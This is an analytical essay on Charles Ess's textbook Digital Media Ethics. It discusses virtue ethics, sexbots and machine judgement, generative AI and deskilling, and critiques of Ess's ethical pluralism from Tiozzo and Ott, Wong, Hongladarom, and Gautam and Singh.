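For online friendship, Ess relies mainly on the philosopher Shannon Vallor. She argues that close friendships need patience and perseverance, which people have usually learned in situations they could not easily leave. A bored child visiting an elderly relative, for example, has to stay and gradually learns to make conversation. The other person's gaze helps too, because turning away from someone's face is ruder than closing a browser window. Online, anyone can easily leave a dull or difficult exchange,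 so people who do most of their talking there may never get enough practice at being patient and persevering.

Ess compares them to young musicians who would rather not do their scales. He is concerned about whether people who get used to clicking away from a friend's blog will still put up with harder conversations offline, though he doesn't think clicking away is wrong in itself. Vallor's argument is philosophical, about what practice ought to do, and Ess asks students to use their own media logs to judge it. The argument also works only if online conversation replaces offline conversation. For example, a teenager who messages a grandmother every day may be practising more patience than one who visits her twice a year.

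Ess also worries about the role of approval on social networks. Users describe themselves in categories that suit advertisers, and Facebook at the time gave them a "like" button but no way to show dislike, which rewards popularity over honesty. He thinks people who depend heavily on others' approval are more vulnerable to cyberbullying. He suggests that reading and writing might strengthen the individual side of the self, and he asks students what balance between the two sides they want.

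### From optimism to the "post-digital"

In the preface to the third edition, Ess dates the peak of optimism about the internet to around 2012. Journalists had called the Arab uprisings "Facebook revolutions". By his account, governments then crushed them everywhere except Tunisia, partly by learning to censor and manipulate social media themselves. Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the US National Security Agency was carrying out mass surveillance. A scandal followed over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. Ess blames the firm and fake news for manipulating the American election and the Brexit vote in 2016, but doesn't estimate how many votes this changed.

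Ess describes the world of 2020 as a choice between two systems. One is "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's name for businesses that profit from recording what people do. The other is the Chinese Social Credit System, through which the state rewards and punishes conduct. He says both treat people like rats in the cages of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who controlled animals' behaviour with rewards. The comparison omits an important difference, since people can close a Facebook account, despite the drawbacks, but can't opt out of their government.

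Ess also finds reasons for hope. The EU had introduced a stronger privacy law, and American regulators were moving to fine Facebook about five billion dollars. More people were trying to spend less time online, which had seemed eccentric six years earlier. He calls this outlook "post-digital", though the term doesn't mean that digital technology is over. As Ess explained in 2017, people still have bodies and so remain "analogue" beings, however much of their lives passes through digital devices, and the question is how to combine the analogue and the digital well.

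Some of the new material follows from this. "Death online" covers suicide websites and memorial pages, which raise questions about censorship and whether people have a right to be forgotten. "Slow technology" is design that encourages people to pause and reflect. Its case study is the Fairphone, a smartphone whose makers try to use fairly sourced materials and make it easy to repair. Ess's *Ethical Challenges in Information Technology*, a set of lecture slides from 2017, had already used the phone as an opening example. The Fairphone raises the question of what people owe to the workers who make their devices, which a book about users can easily miss.

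The third edition also covers Big Data, artificial intelligence and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection). Ess recognized in 2017 that these could make the subject unmanageable, because if shoes and refrigerators become digital media, digital media ethics includes nearly everything. He responded by concentrating on the devices that ordinary people use every day, but this will exclude less and less as more ordinary objects go online.

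In the chapter on sex and games, Ess added #Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry, and newer research on the harms and benefits of violent and sexual content in games. The opening chapter keeps the Todd case but improves an exercise on whether coverage of the case was a "moral panic". In 2014, students started from news stories and a Wikipedia article, while in 2020 they compare press coverage with survey research on what bothers children online.

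To make room for the new material, Ess dropped dozens of references, several case studies and some exercises, which he calls "killing my darlings". The title of chapter 4 no longer mentions citizen journalism, and the contents list no longer includes a glossary.

### Why virtue ethics gained ground

CIRCA lists virtue ethics among the theories in the first edition's final chapter, beside utilitarianism and deontology. By the second edition, Ess thought virtue ethics had become "strikingly more significant", and by the third he called it "even more central".

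One of his reasons is that virtue ethics suits relational selves, because virtue ethicists have always treated people as social beings whose happiness depends on others. Another is that versions of it exist in Greek, Confucian, Buddhist and indigenous traditions, which is useful when media cross borders. Character matters in all these traditions, but the ideal character is not the same in each. Ess himself contrasts Confucian filial piety with Kant's motto that people should dare to use their own understanding.

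Computer ethicists and some engineers were also turning to virtue ethics. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, had drawn on ideas of human flourishing in the 1950s, but later computer ethicists mostly used utilitarianism and deontology. In Ess's opinion, the person who did most to reverse this was Vallor, whose *Technology and the Virtues* appeared in 2016. In a two-year project, Bendert Zevenbergen and his colleagues consulted computer scientists who study networks and concluded that virtue ethics should guide internet research and engineering.

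In 2020 Ess went further and wrote that virtue ethics, along with deontology, had become central to the ethical standards for AI that the EU and the IEEE, an international association of engineers, were developing. He said that Sarah Spiekermann's use of virtue ethics in design underlies the IEEE's initiative.

Ess's claim is harder to accept for the EU. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI set out seven requirements, including privacy, transparency and accountability. These apply to systems and the organisations that run them, and they fit deontology much more obviously than virtue ethics. *Ethical aspects of ChatGPT* (2024) examines the seven requirements from the standpoint of virtue ethics, but only as one of four perspectives that the article itself proposes. Virtue ethics is clearly compatible with the EU's guidance, but Ess makes a stronger claim than that.

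### Sexbots

Sexbots, robots designed for sex with humans, are new in the third edition. Ess had already discussed the arguments about them in his 2017 encyclopedia article. He starts with *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), in which David Levy predicts that by about 2050 robots will converse on any subject and have emotions like ours. Levy thinks these emotions will be good enough even if they are only simulated. If a robot says "I love you" and behaves accordingly, he sees no reason to doubt it.

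Levy's defence is essentially utilitarian. People already get comfort from pets, so they could get it from robots. He expects fewer teenage pregnancies and sexually transmitted diseases, company for lonely people, and quicker recovery from a broken relationship. He also thinks robots could replace prostitutes, and looks forward to "great sex on tap for everyone, 24/7".

The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who had studied robots as therapy for autistic children, launched a campaign in 2015 to ban sexbots. Her main objection is that a man who pays for sex can ignore what the woman feels, and that a robot designed on this model would teach its owner to treat people as things. She adds that most sexbots are made to look like young, attractive women, which reinforces stereotypes. She also disputes Levy's forecast, because prostitution has grown alongside sex toys and online pornography. This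 correlation counts against Levy's assumption that substitutes will reduce demand, though it doesn't show that one caused the other.

The philosopher John Sullins objects to the simulated emotions as a deception that exploits an evolved weakness, our readiness to feel that a machine cares. The charge of deception is weaker when buyers know what they have bought, but they can still be exploited, because people can feel cared for by a machine even when they know better. Sullins also takes from Plato's *Symposium* the idea that lovers only half know what they need. They discover the rest from a partner who surprises them and sometimes refuses them, so a lover made to order would leave them with nothing to discover.

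Ess combines these objections with Sara Ruddick's account of "complete sex", in which partners want each other as particular people. He emphasises mutual desire, in which each partner desires the other and wants the other to welcome that desire. A robot that only imitates desire cannot desire in this way, so complete sex with it is impossible. Ess compares such a robot to a zombie, a philosopher's term for something that behaves like a person but has no inner experience, and suspects that "zombie sex" would soon become boring.

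This doesn't lead Ess to support a ban. Ruddick thought that pleasurable sex could be good without being complete, and Ess allows that sexbots might help people whose disabilities or social difficulties keep them from finding a partner. His remaining worry is what Vallor calls "deskilling", the loss of a virtue through lack of practice. A robot never needs forgiveness or tests its owner's patience, so the owner could become worse at loving people. This danger is greatest for people who would otherwise have had human partners. People with no prospect of a relationship, for whom Ess is most willing to allow the robots, have much less practice to lose.

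Virtue ethicists can also be more hopeful than Ess. In *Designing Virtuous Sex Robots*, Peeters and Haselager (2019) use the same theory to ask how designers could make robots that help users develop virtues. For example, a robot that sometimes refused might give its owner practice in accepting refusal. Experiments are needed to test whether this would carry over to human partners, and whether deskilling happens at all.

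### Can a machine have practical judgement?

Ess's case against sexbots depends partly on a claim about what computers can do. In *Phronēsis, Love, and “Complete Sex”*, a 2016 conference abstract, he wrote that practical judgement, consciousness and genuine emotion "remain computationally intractable". The word "remain" makes this a claim about the technology at the time. In 2017 he wrote that real emotions in machines were out of reach and would probably stay so for a very long time. In *Digital love and sex?*, an abstract for a talk, he also put sophisticated sexbots decades away.

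The philosophers Groff and Symons later made a stronger version of the claim. In *Is AI Capable of Full Moral Virtue?* (2023), they argue that practical judgement is by definition a power that nobody can turn into a program. If they are right, even better computers will lack practical judgement. But they acknowledge that their conclusion commits them to a metaphysics in which some powers are more than regular sequences of events. Someone who rejects that metaphysics can reasonably ask for a test of how well a machine judges particular cases.

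Part of Levy's forecast has come true early, because chatbots can already converse on almost any subject. Ess never made conversation the test of love, so this doesn't refute him. But Levy's question is now more urgent, because people can tell much less from a machine's words about whether it thinks or feels anything.

The third edition came out almost three years before ChatGPT, but Ess has since written about generative AI in an essay for the study *Being Human in 2035* (Ess, 2025), which is far gloomier than his textbook prefaces. He describes students who have ChatGPT summarise their reading and write their essays, and likens them to Kierkegaard's schoolboys, who think they are cheating the teacher when they copy answers from the back of the book. As well as deskilling, he now worries about "no-skilling", in which a generation never gets the chance to acquire a skill. He fears that citizens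 without practice in judgement will be unable to sustain a democracy, though he very much hopes he is wrong.

Ess is more guarded about machines in this essay, writing that AI systems cannot fully reproduce human practical judgement, "at least as currently designed and implemented". His claim about people has become firmer since the second edition, where he used Vallor's work to ask whether social media might weaken patience and perseverance. By 2025 he says that her research "showed" how social media's design threatened these virtues, and that the decline has become "painfully clear", but he cites no measurements of it.

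The worry about students would still apply even if he were wrong about machines. People who used a chatbot with perfect judgement would still get no practice at making judgements themselves, and they might be tempted to rely on it more.

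## How have teachers and philosophers judged the book?

Reviewers have mostly liked *Digital Media Ethics* as a textbook. Philosophers have been more critical of ethical pluralism, Ess's view that cultures can interpret and apply shared norms differently.

### Reviews and classroom use

Robert Brand (2009) reviewed the first edition in *Rhodes Journalism Review* and wrote that the last chapter, on ethical theory, would alone earn the book a place on a journalism teacher's shelf. He also thought the case studies would work in journalism classes, although most of them don't come from the news. His one complaint was that Ess doesn't distinguish communication media from communication tools, and so counts both phones and video games as "digital media". Ess could reply that a phone is now both, but student journalists still need the distinction, because publishing a photograph with a phone carries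 different duties from calling a friend with it.

The reviewer for digitalethics.org, in *Digital Media Ethics by Charles Ess*, had no complaints about the first edition. The reviewer particularly liked the writing exercises, because classroom discussions of ethics can quickly turn into an exchange of opinions. The reviewer also liked how Ess matches topics with theories, such as online pornography with feminist ethics and virtue ethics.

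*Times Higher Education* was less enthusiastic in September 2009. Its short review ends with the question "Would you recommend it?" and the answer "As a stimulating introduction, sometimes." The reviewer doesn't explain the "sometimes". The publisher's publicity shortened the verdict to "A stimulating introduction." It also quotes Brand's praise but omits his complaint.

This is a reason to be careful with two other favourable reviews, known here only from extracts the publisher chose. A reviewer in *Media, Culture & Society* called the first edition clear and "appropriately simple", and noted its vivid examples, including slavery and infant suicide bombers. A reviewer in *New Media & Society* ranked the third edition "among the very best textbooks on technology ethics". Neither extract names the reviewer or includes criticism.

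The warmest praise comes from Luciano Floridi, whose foreword to the third edition commends Ess for a pluralism "without the bitter aftertaste of some crypto-relativism" and for bringing Eastern and Western ethics together. Floridi is a distinguished philosopher, but he is not independent of the book. Ess uses his comparison of personal information to a person's body in the chapter on privacy, and Floridi told readers when he announced the first edition on his blog that he had written its foreword.

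There is less evidence about what happens in classrooms. The University of Athens's course website has a copy of the second edition in a folder for a 2020–21 media course, so somebody there has probably taught from it. In his preface to the third edition, Ess calls the book a "pedagogical success", based on comments from colleagues and students who used it. People who enjoyed a course are more likely to send such comments, and their enjoyment doesn't show that they learned to reason better. Neither Ess nor the reviewers cites a study of what students learned.

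### Tiozzo and Ott's objection to pluralism

The most thorough review is by Marco Tiozzo and Torbjörn Ott (2021), who discussed the third edition in the Swedish journal *Tidskrift för politisk filosofi*. They recommend the book as an introduction to digital ethics, find Ess knowledgeable and engaging, and like that he discusses sexbots without telling readers what to conclude. They also say that he repeats himself and that some of his examples are dated, such as the CDs and file-sharing in the chapter on copying.

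Ess seems to have anticipated the complaint about CDs, because in the acknowledgements he thanks researchers in an international association for advice on how people still used them. The argument about whether copying is theft doesn't depend on CDs, but students who pay for a streaming service may never have felt the temptation Ess wants them to examine.

Tiozzo and Ott object mainly to the book's pluralism. Philosophers use "pluralism" for several positions, including the view that there are many values with no common scale and the view that several ethical theories can be right at once. Tiozzo and Ott find it very unclear which position Ess holds, and doubt that he is a pluralist at all.

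A monist can also accept that cultures share a norm and differ only in how they apply it. A utilitarian, for example, could defend the death penalty in a country where it deters murderers and oppose it where it doesn't, applying one norm in both places. Ess also says that our shared norms cannot justify genocide, racism or violence against women, which sounds like monism to Tiozzo and Ott. They think a real pluralist would accept that the moralities of different cultures are based on different norms.

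If cultures understand a norm in incompatible ways, they agree on it only in words. Tiozzo and Ott think this is true of privacy, which Ess describes as individual in the United States and collective in Thailand. They draw on the philosopher F. E. Snare, who argued in 1980 that it is hard to show moral agreement underneath moral diversity. Nearly every culture has rules about property, decency and freedom, but the rules may differ. Even two cultures with the same norms may rank them differently, for example by disagreeing about whether courage comes before justice.

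The charge of monism fits Ess's example of failing kidneys. He says three societies treated kidney patients so differently because of how much each could afford, and a utilitarian could give the same explanation. Wealth doesn't explain the difference over privacy, which Ess traces to different views of the self. In that case, the more serious charge is that the agreement is merely verbal.

Ess has a possible answer, which he sets out most fully in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism* (Ess, 2020), a journal article from the year before the review. He contrasts Aristotle's example, "healthy", whose senses are related, with "bat", whose two meanings, a flying mammal and a wooden stick, are unrelated. He thinks American and Thai privacy are related as the senses of "healthy" are, so they have more in common than a word but are not the same thing. Tiozzo and Ott don't consider this possibility.

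This kind of explanation works for "healthy" because we know what a healthy body is and can use that to explain why we call diets and complexions healthy. Privacy needs a similar explanation of what the different customs have in common. In the article, Ess says that they all point towards "privacy", but this is like saying that diets and complexions are both healthy because they both relate to the healthy. He could say instead that the customs all protect people from harmful exposure. That would be a real agreement, but a monist could then adopt this protection as the one norm and let each society apply it.

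The same is true of an example from the ethics committee that Ess chaired. Norway restricts the recording of people in public much more tightly than the United States does, but in both countries the expectations of the people concerned matter most. This shared norm is clear enough to guide a researcher, and a monist can easily accept it, since people's expectations are facts that differ between the two countries.

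Perhaps Ess should accept that his position is a tolerant kind of monism. In *2021 Summer Issue Special* (2021), his introduction to a journal issue about his pluralism, he blames monism for harms including slavery and colonialism. But those harms come mostly from monists' confidence that their own norms are the right ones. Someone can believe that only one set of norms is correct while doubting that their own society has fully grasped it.

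### What do the cultures share?

Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher who works on Confucian ethics and technology, had raised a similar objection long before, in response to Ess's academic papers. In *What Should We Share?* (2009), Wong starts from the premise that any ethics used between cultures should entitle people who agree on a norm to condemn a party who breaks it. He then asks what it could mean for cultures to share norms and remain different.

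Cultures might share a norm but interpret it differently, which is the most natural reading of Ess. Wong thinks this leaves too much freedom. Without a standard for what counts as a legitimate shared point of reference, people can defend contradictory interpretations with almost any fact and nobody can condemn anyone, which leads to the relativism that Ess wants to avoid.

Alternatively, they might share a norm with a fairly fixed meaning but justify it differently. Wong's example is Soraj Hongladarom's defence of privacy, in which a Buddhist protects privacy because it guards against greed, and an American because autonomy depends on it. This reading is a better defence against Tiozzo and Ott, because people who support the same rule for different reasons still agree on the rule, not just on a word.

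Wong is not satisfied with it either, because no culture has only one set of reasons. Western utilitarians and deontologists often reach opposite conclusions about the same norm. Confucians belong to several schools, and Chinese culture also includes Daoists and Buddhists. A culture may therefore supply good reasons both for and against a norm, and Wong concludes that possibly no norm could ever be shared. This shows only that agreement is not guaranteed. Americans and Thai Buddhists can find out whether they agree about privacy by comparing the rules they would support.

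Wong also considers practical reasons, such as the economic cost to a government of censoring the internet. These might persuade people who share no moral beliefs. But a government that ignored these reasons would only be incompetent, and its critics could not say it had done wrong. Economic progress is also not a neutral standard, since some cultures value it more than others.

He suggests looking for shared values, such as human flourishing, instead of shared norms, but admits that he hasn't shown this will work. People disagree about what flourishing is at least as much as about privacy, so they would still need a way to choose between interpretations.

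Wong later put further objections to Ess at a symposium in Oxford in December 2019, and Ess answers them in his 2020 article. One objection was that people could use pluralism to excuse obvious evils. Ess replies that people can misuse any doctrine. Just war theory, for example, forbids armies to target civilians but permits some unintended civilian deaths, and governments have cynically used this permission to excuse large numbers of them. Unlike pluralism, however, just war theory states what it forbids, which is how critics can tell that a government is abusing it.

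Wong also objects that pluralism tolerates too much, and asks how anyone could tell a bad interpretation from a good one. Ess replies that people with practical judgement will correct their mistakes, as Plato's ship's pilot does. But a society that misjudges what privacy requires may carry on contentedly for centuries, without the clear sign of error that a pilot gets from hitting the rocks. Ess describes the sort of person who could recognise a bad interpretation, but doesn't explain how they would do it.

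Ess concedes more to Wong's objection that pluralism can't settle conflicts and that we sometimes have to take a stand. He agrees that pluralism won't resolve every conflict, and that taking a stand might "shade into an ethical monism". Like Kant, he starts from human freedom and derives from it respect, equality and rights, including a right to disobey. He says we should be "pluralistic about ethical pluralism" and treat it as one tool among several. His reply partly anticipates what Tiozzo and Ott would say a year later, because Ess now holds the norms that rule out racism and genocide in the way a monist would.

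Hongladarom (2021) tries to supply the missing shared point. *Charles Ess's Pros Hen Ethical Pluralism* retells the Indian parable of the blind men who each touch a different part of the same elephant and quarrel about what it is like. Hongladarom argues that in ethics the elephant is the social reality of a particular time, meaning the beliefs and goals that people in a connected world have in fact come to share. Countries that trade and communicate with one another need many of the same norms, and nearly all of them have joined the United Nations and profess its principles.

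He tests this on a Thai view of privacy that is harder to reconcile with the American one than the family privacy Ess describes. Traditionally, he says, more powerful Thais had more privacy, and ordinary people could expect little. Younger Thais increasingly regard privacy as everyone's right, and he cites the youth protests of 2020 as a sign of the wider change. But he admits that if a society firmly supported the old hierarchy, it and a liberal society would have different endpoints, though they might still agree that killing and cheating are wrong.

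This candid answer largely supports Tiozzo and Ott on privacy. A right that everybody has and a privilege of the powerful are different norms, not two interpretations of the same one. If Thais come to accept the liberal view, the disagreement will end because one side has changed its mind, leaving nothing for a pluralist to reconcile.

Hongladarom's proposal also makes right and wrong depend on which beliefs happen to prevail. He imagines a machine that returns Europe to the Middle Ages, and accepts that equal privacy would then no longer be the norm. He thinks this very unlikely and says people can always try to persuade one another. But on this theory, a Thai who demanded equal privacy a century ago would have been mistaken until enough others agreed, while reformers usually think they were right all along.

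Ess welcomes the proposal in his 2021 introduction but notes the well-known difficulty of deriving what ought to be from what is. He thanks his critics for help with limitations he had long known about but had never been able to address adequately.

In another article in the same issue, Rockwell Clancy applies Ess's pluralism even to the Chinese Social Credit System, which Ess criticises in the textbook. By Ess's summary, Clancy argues that every large society has to get strangers to cooperate. Western societies long relied on belief in a god who watches and punishes, and China, where trust had centred on family and local ties, is trying to solve the same problem with social credit. Clancy says this is not a moral defence of the system. That reservation is important because two practices can share a goal while one of them is still wrong. Finding a shared goal may help people understand each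 other, but they need some other standard to decide what to permit.

Ess has not answered Tiozzo and Ott directly in either article. He published the first before their review appeared, and he doesn't mention them in the second.

### The charge of Western bias

On pluralism, Ayesha Gautam and Deepa Singh, philosophers at the University of Delhi, ask in *Building Bridges* (2021) why cultures need to share anything before they start talking, whereas Tiozzo and Ott doubt that cultures share as much as Ess thinks. Most of Gautam and Singh's criticism concerns information ethics in general, whose theories they say Western scholars designed and then imposed on everyone else. For example, they question whether India should adopt European ideas of consent and privacy wholesale in its data protection law, when Europeans had lived with an earlier law since 1995 and Indians had no such preparation.

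Gautam and Singh consider Ess's pluralism an improvement, but complain that it assumes there are shared norms or points of reference. They would begin instead with *Samvād*, a method of dialogue from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. Before reaching a conclusion, each participant must set out the opponent's position honestly and add arguments for it that the opponent may have missed. They apply this to WhatsApp, which in 2021 told Indian users to accept new terms on sharing data with Facebook or stop using the service. Many left for rival apps, and the company postponed the change. Under *Samvād*, its managers would have had to work through the users' objections while drafting the terms.

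This is good advice for companies and would make a good classroom exercise. But *Samvād* also requires honesty, mutual respect and good faith, and Gautam and Singh acknowledge that expecting such ideal conduct is a weakness of the method. People who accept those requirements already share some important norms, so the objection to Ess applies to *Samvād* as well.

Ess's response to the charge of Western bias changed within a year. In 2020, he argued that an idea is not imperialistic just because it began in Greece, and that Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist and Islamic thinkers have similar forms of pluralism. In 2021, he repeated the point about similar traditions but called Gautam and Singh "absolutely correct" that his pluralism risks remaining exclusively Western. He agreed that philosophers need forms of pluralism with stronger roots outside the West.

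This concession is in tension with the one he made to Wong. When pluralism reaches its limits, Ess defends individual freedom, and his model is Antigone, who in Sophocles' play defies the ruler of Thebes to bury her brother. In the 2021 introduction he worries that relational ethics, including the Confucian kind, could weaken the individual's right to resist authority. So the norms he will not give up are the ones his critics are most likely to call Western. His best defence is that people outside the West claim them too, and he mentions the democracy protests in Thailand, Hong Kong and Myanmar.

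### Generalising about cultures

Tiozzo and Ott also accuse Ess of treating cultures as uniform. He writes as if Scandinavians had one attitude to children's sexuality and Africans generally embraced *ubuntu*. He also explains Chinese values by Confucianism, though it is an open question how far Confucianism still shapes a rapidly changing country of more than a billion people. They find this ironic, because Ess says that such generalisations are only heuristic, a rough aid to thinking.

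Ess makes the same qualification in his academic work, where he calls "culture" a shorthand, useful as a "can-opener" for starting an inquiry that should move on to finer distinctions. He adds that by 2008 leading members of his conference series on culture and technology were recommending that scholars drop the concept. The research from those conferences is varied. For example, Deborah Wheeler found that young Kuwaitis used chatrooms to get round the taboo on unchaperoned conversation between men and women, and some of these conversations led to marriage.

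Averages differ between countries. Gautam and Singh cite a comparison in which Indians mostly connected privacy with their homes and physical space, while Americans connected it with control over information. But they add that Indians differ among themselves by class, caste, region and education. Clancy's article, as Ess summarises it, reports that in important ways people in China are more like people in Zimbabwe, people in Hong Kong more like people in Israel, and people in Singapore more like people in Malaysia, than the three groups are like one another. If so, "Confucian culture" is a poor guide to what people in any of the three places value.

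Ess can fairly defend a generalisation as heuristic when he uses it only to start a discussion, as he does with the Thai identity card in class, but the defence is weaker when he draws a conclusion from it. His argument that American and Thai privacy are two versions of one value assumes that Thais share a view of privacy. Yet the textbook's own account includes Thai activists who opposed the card, and Hongladarom describes a country divided between generations. Wherever Ess writes about what Thais believe, a teacher can ask students which Thais he means and how he knows.
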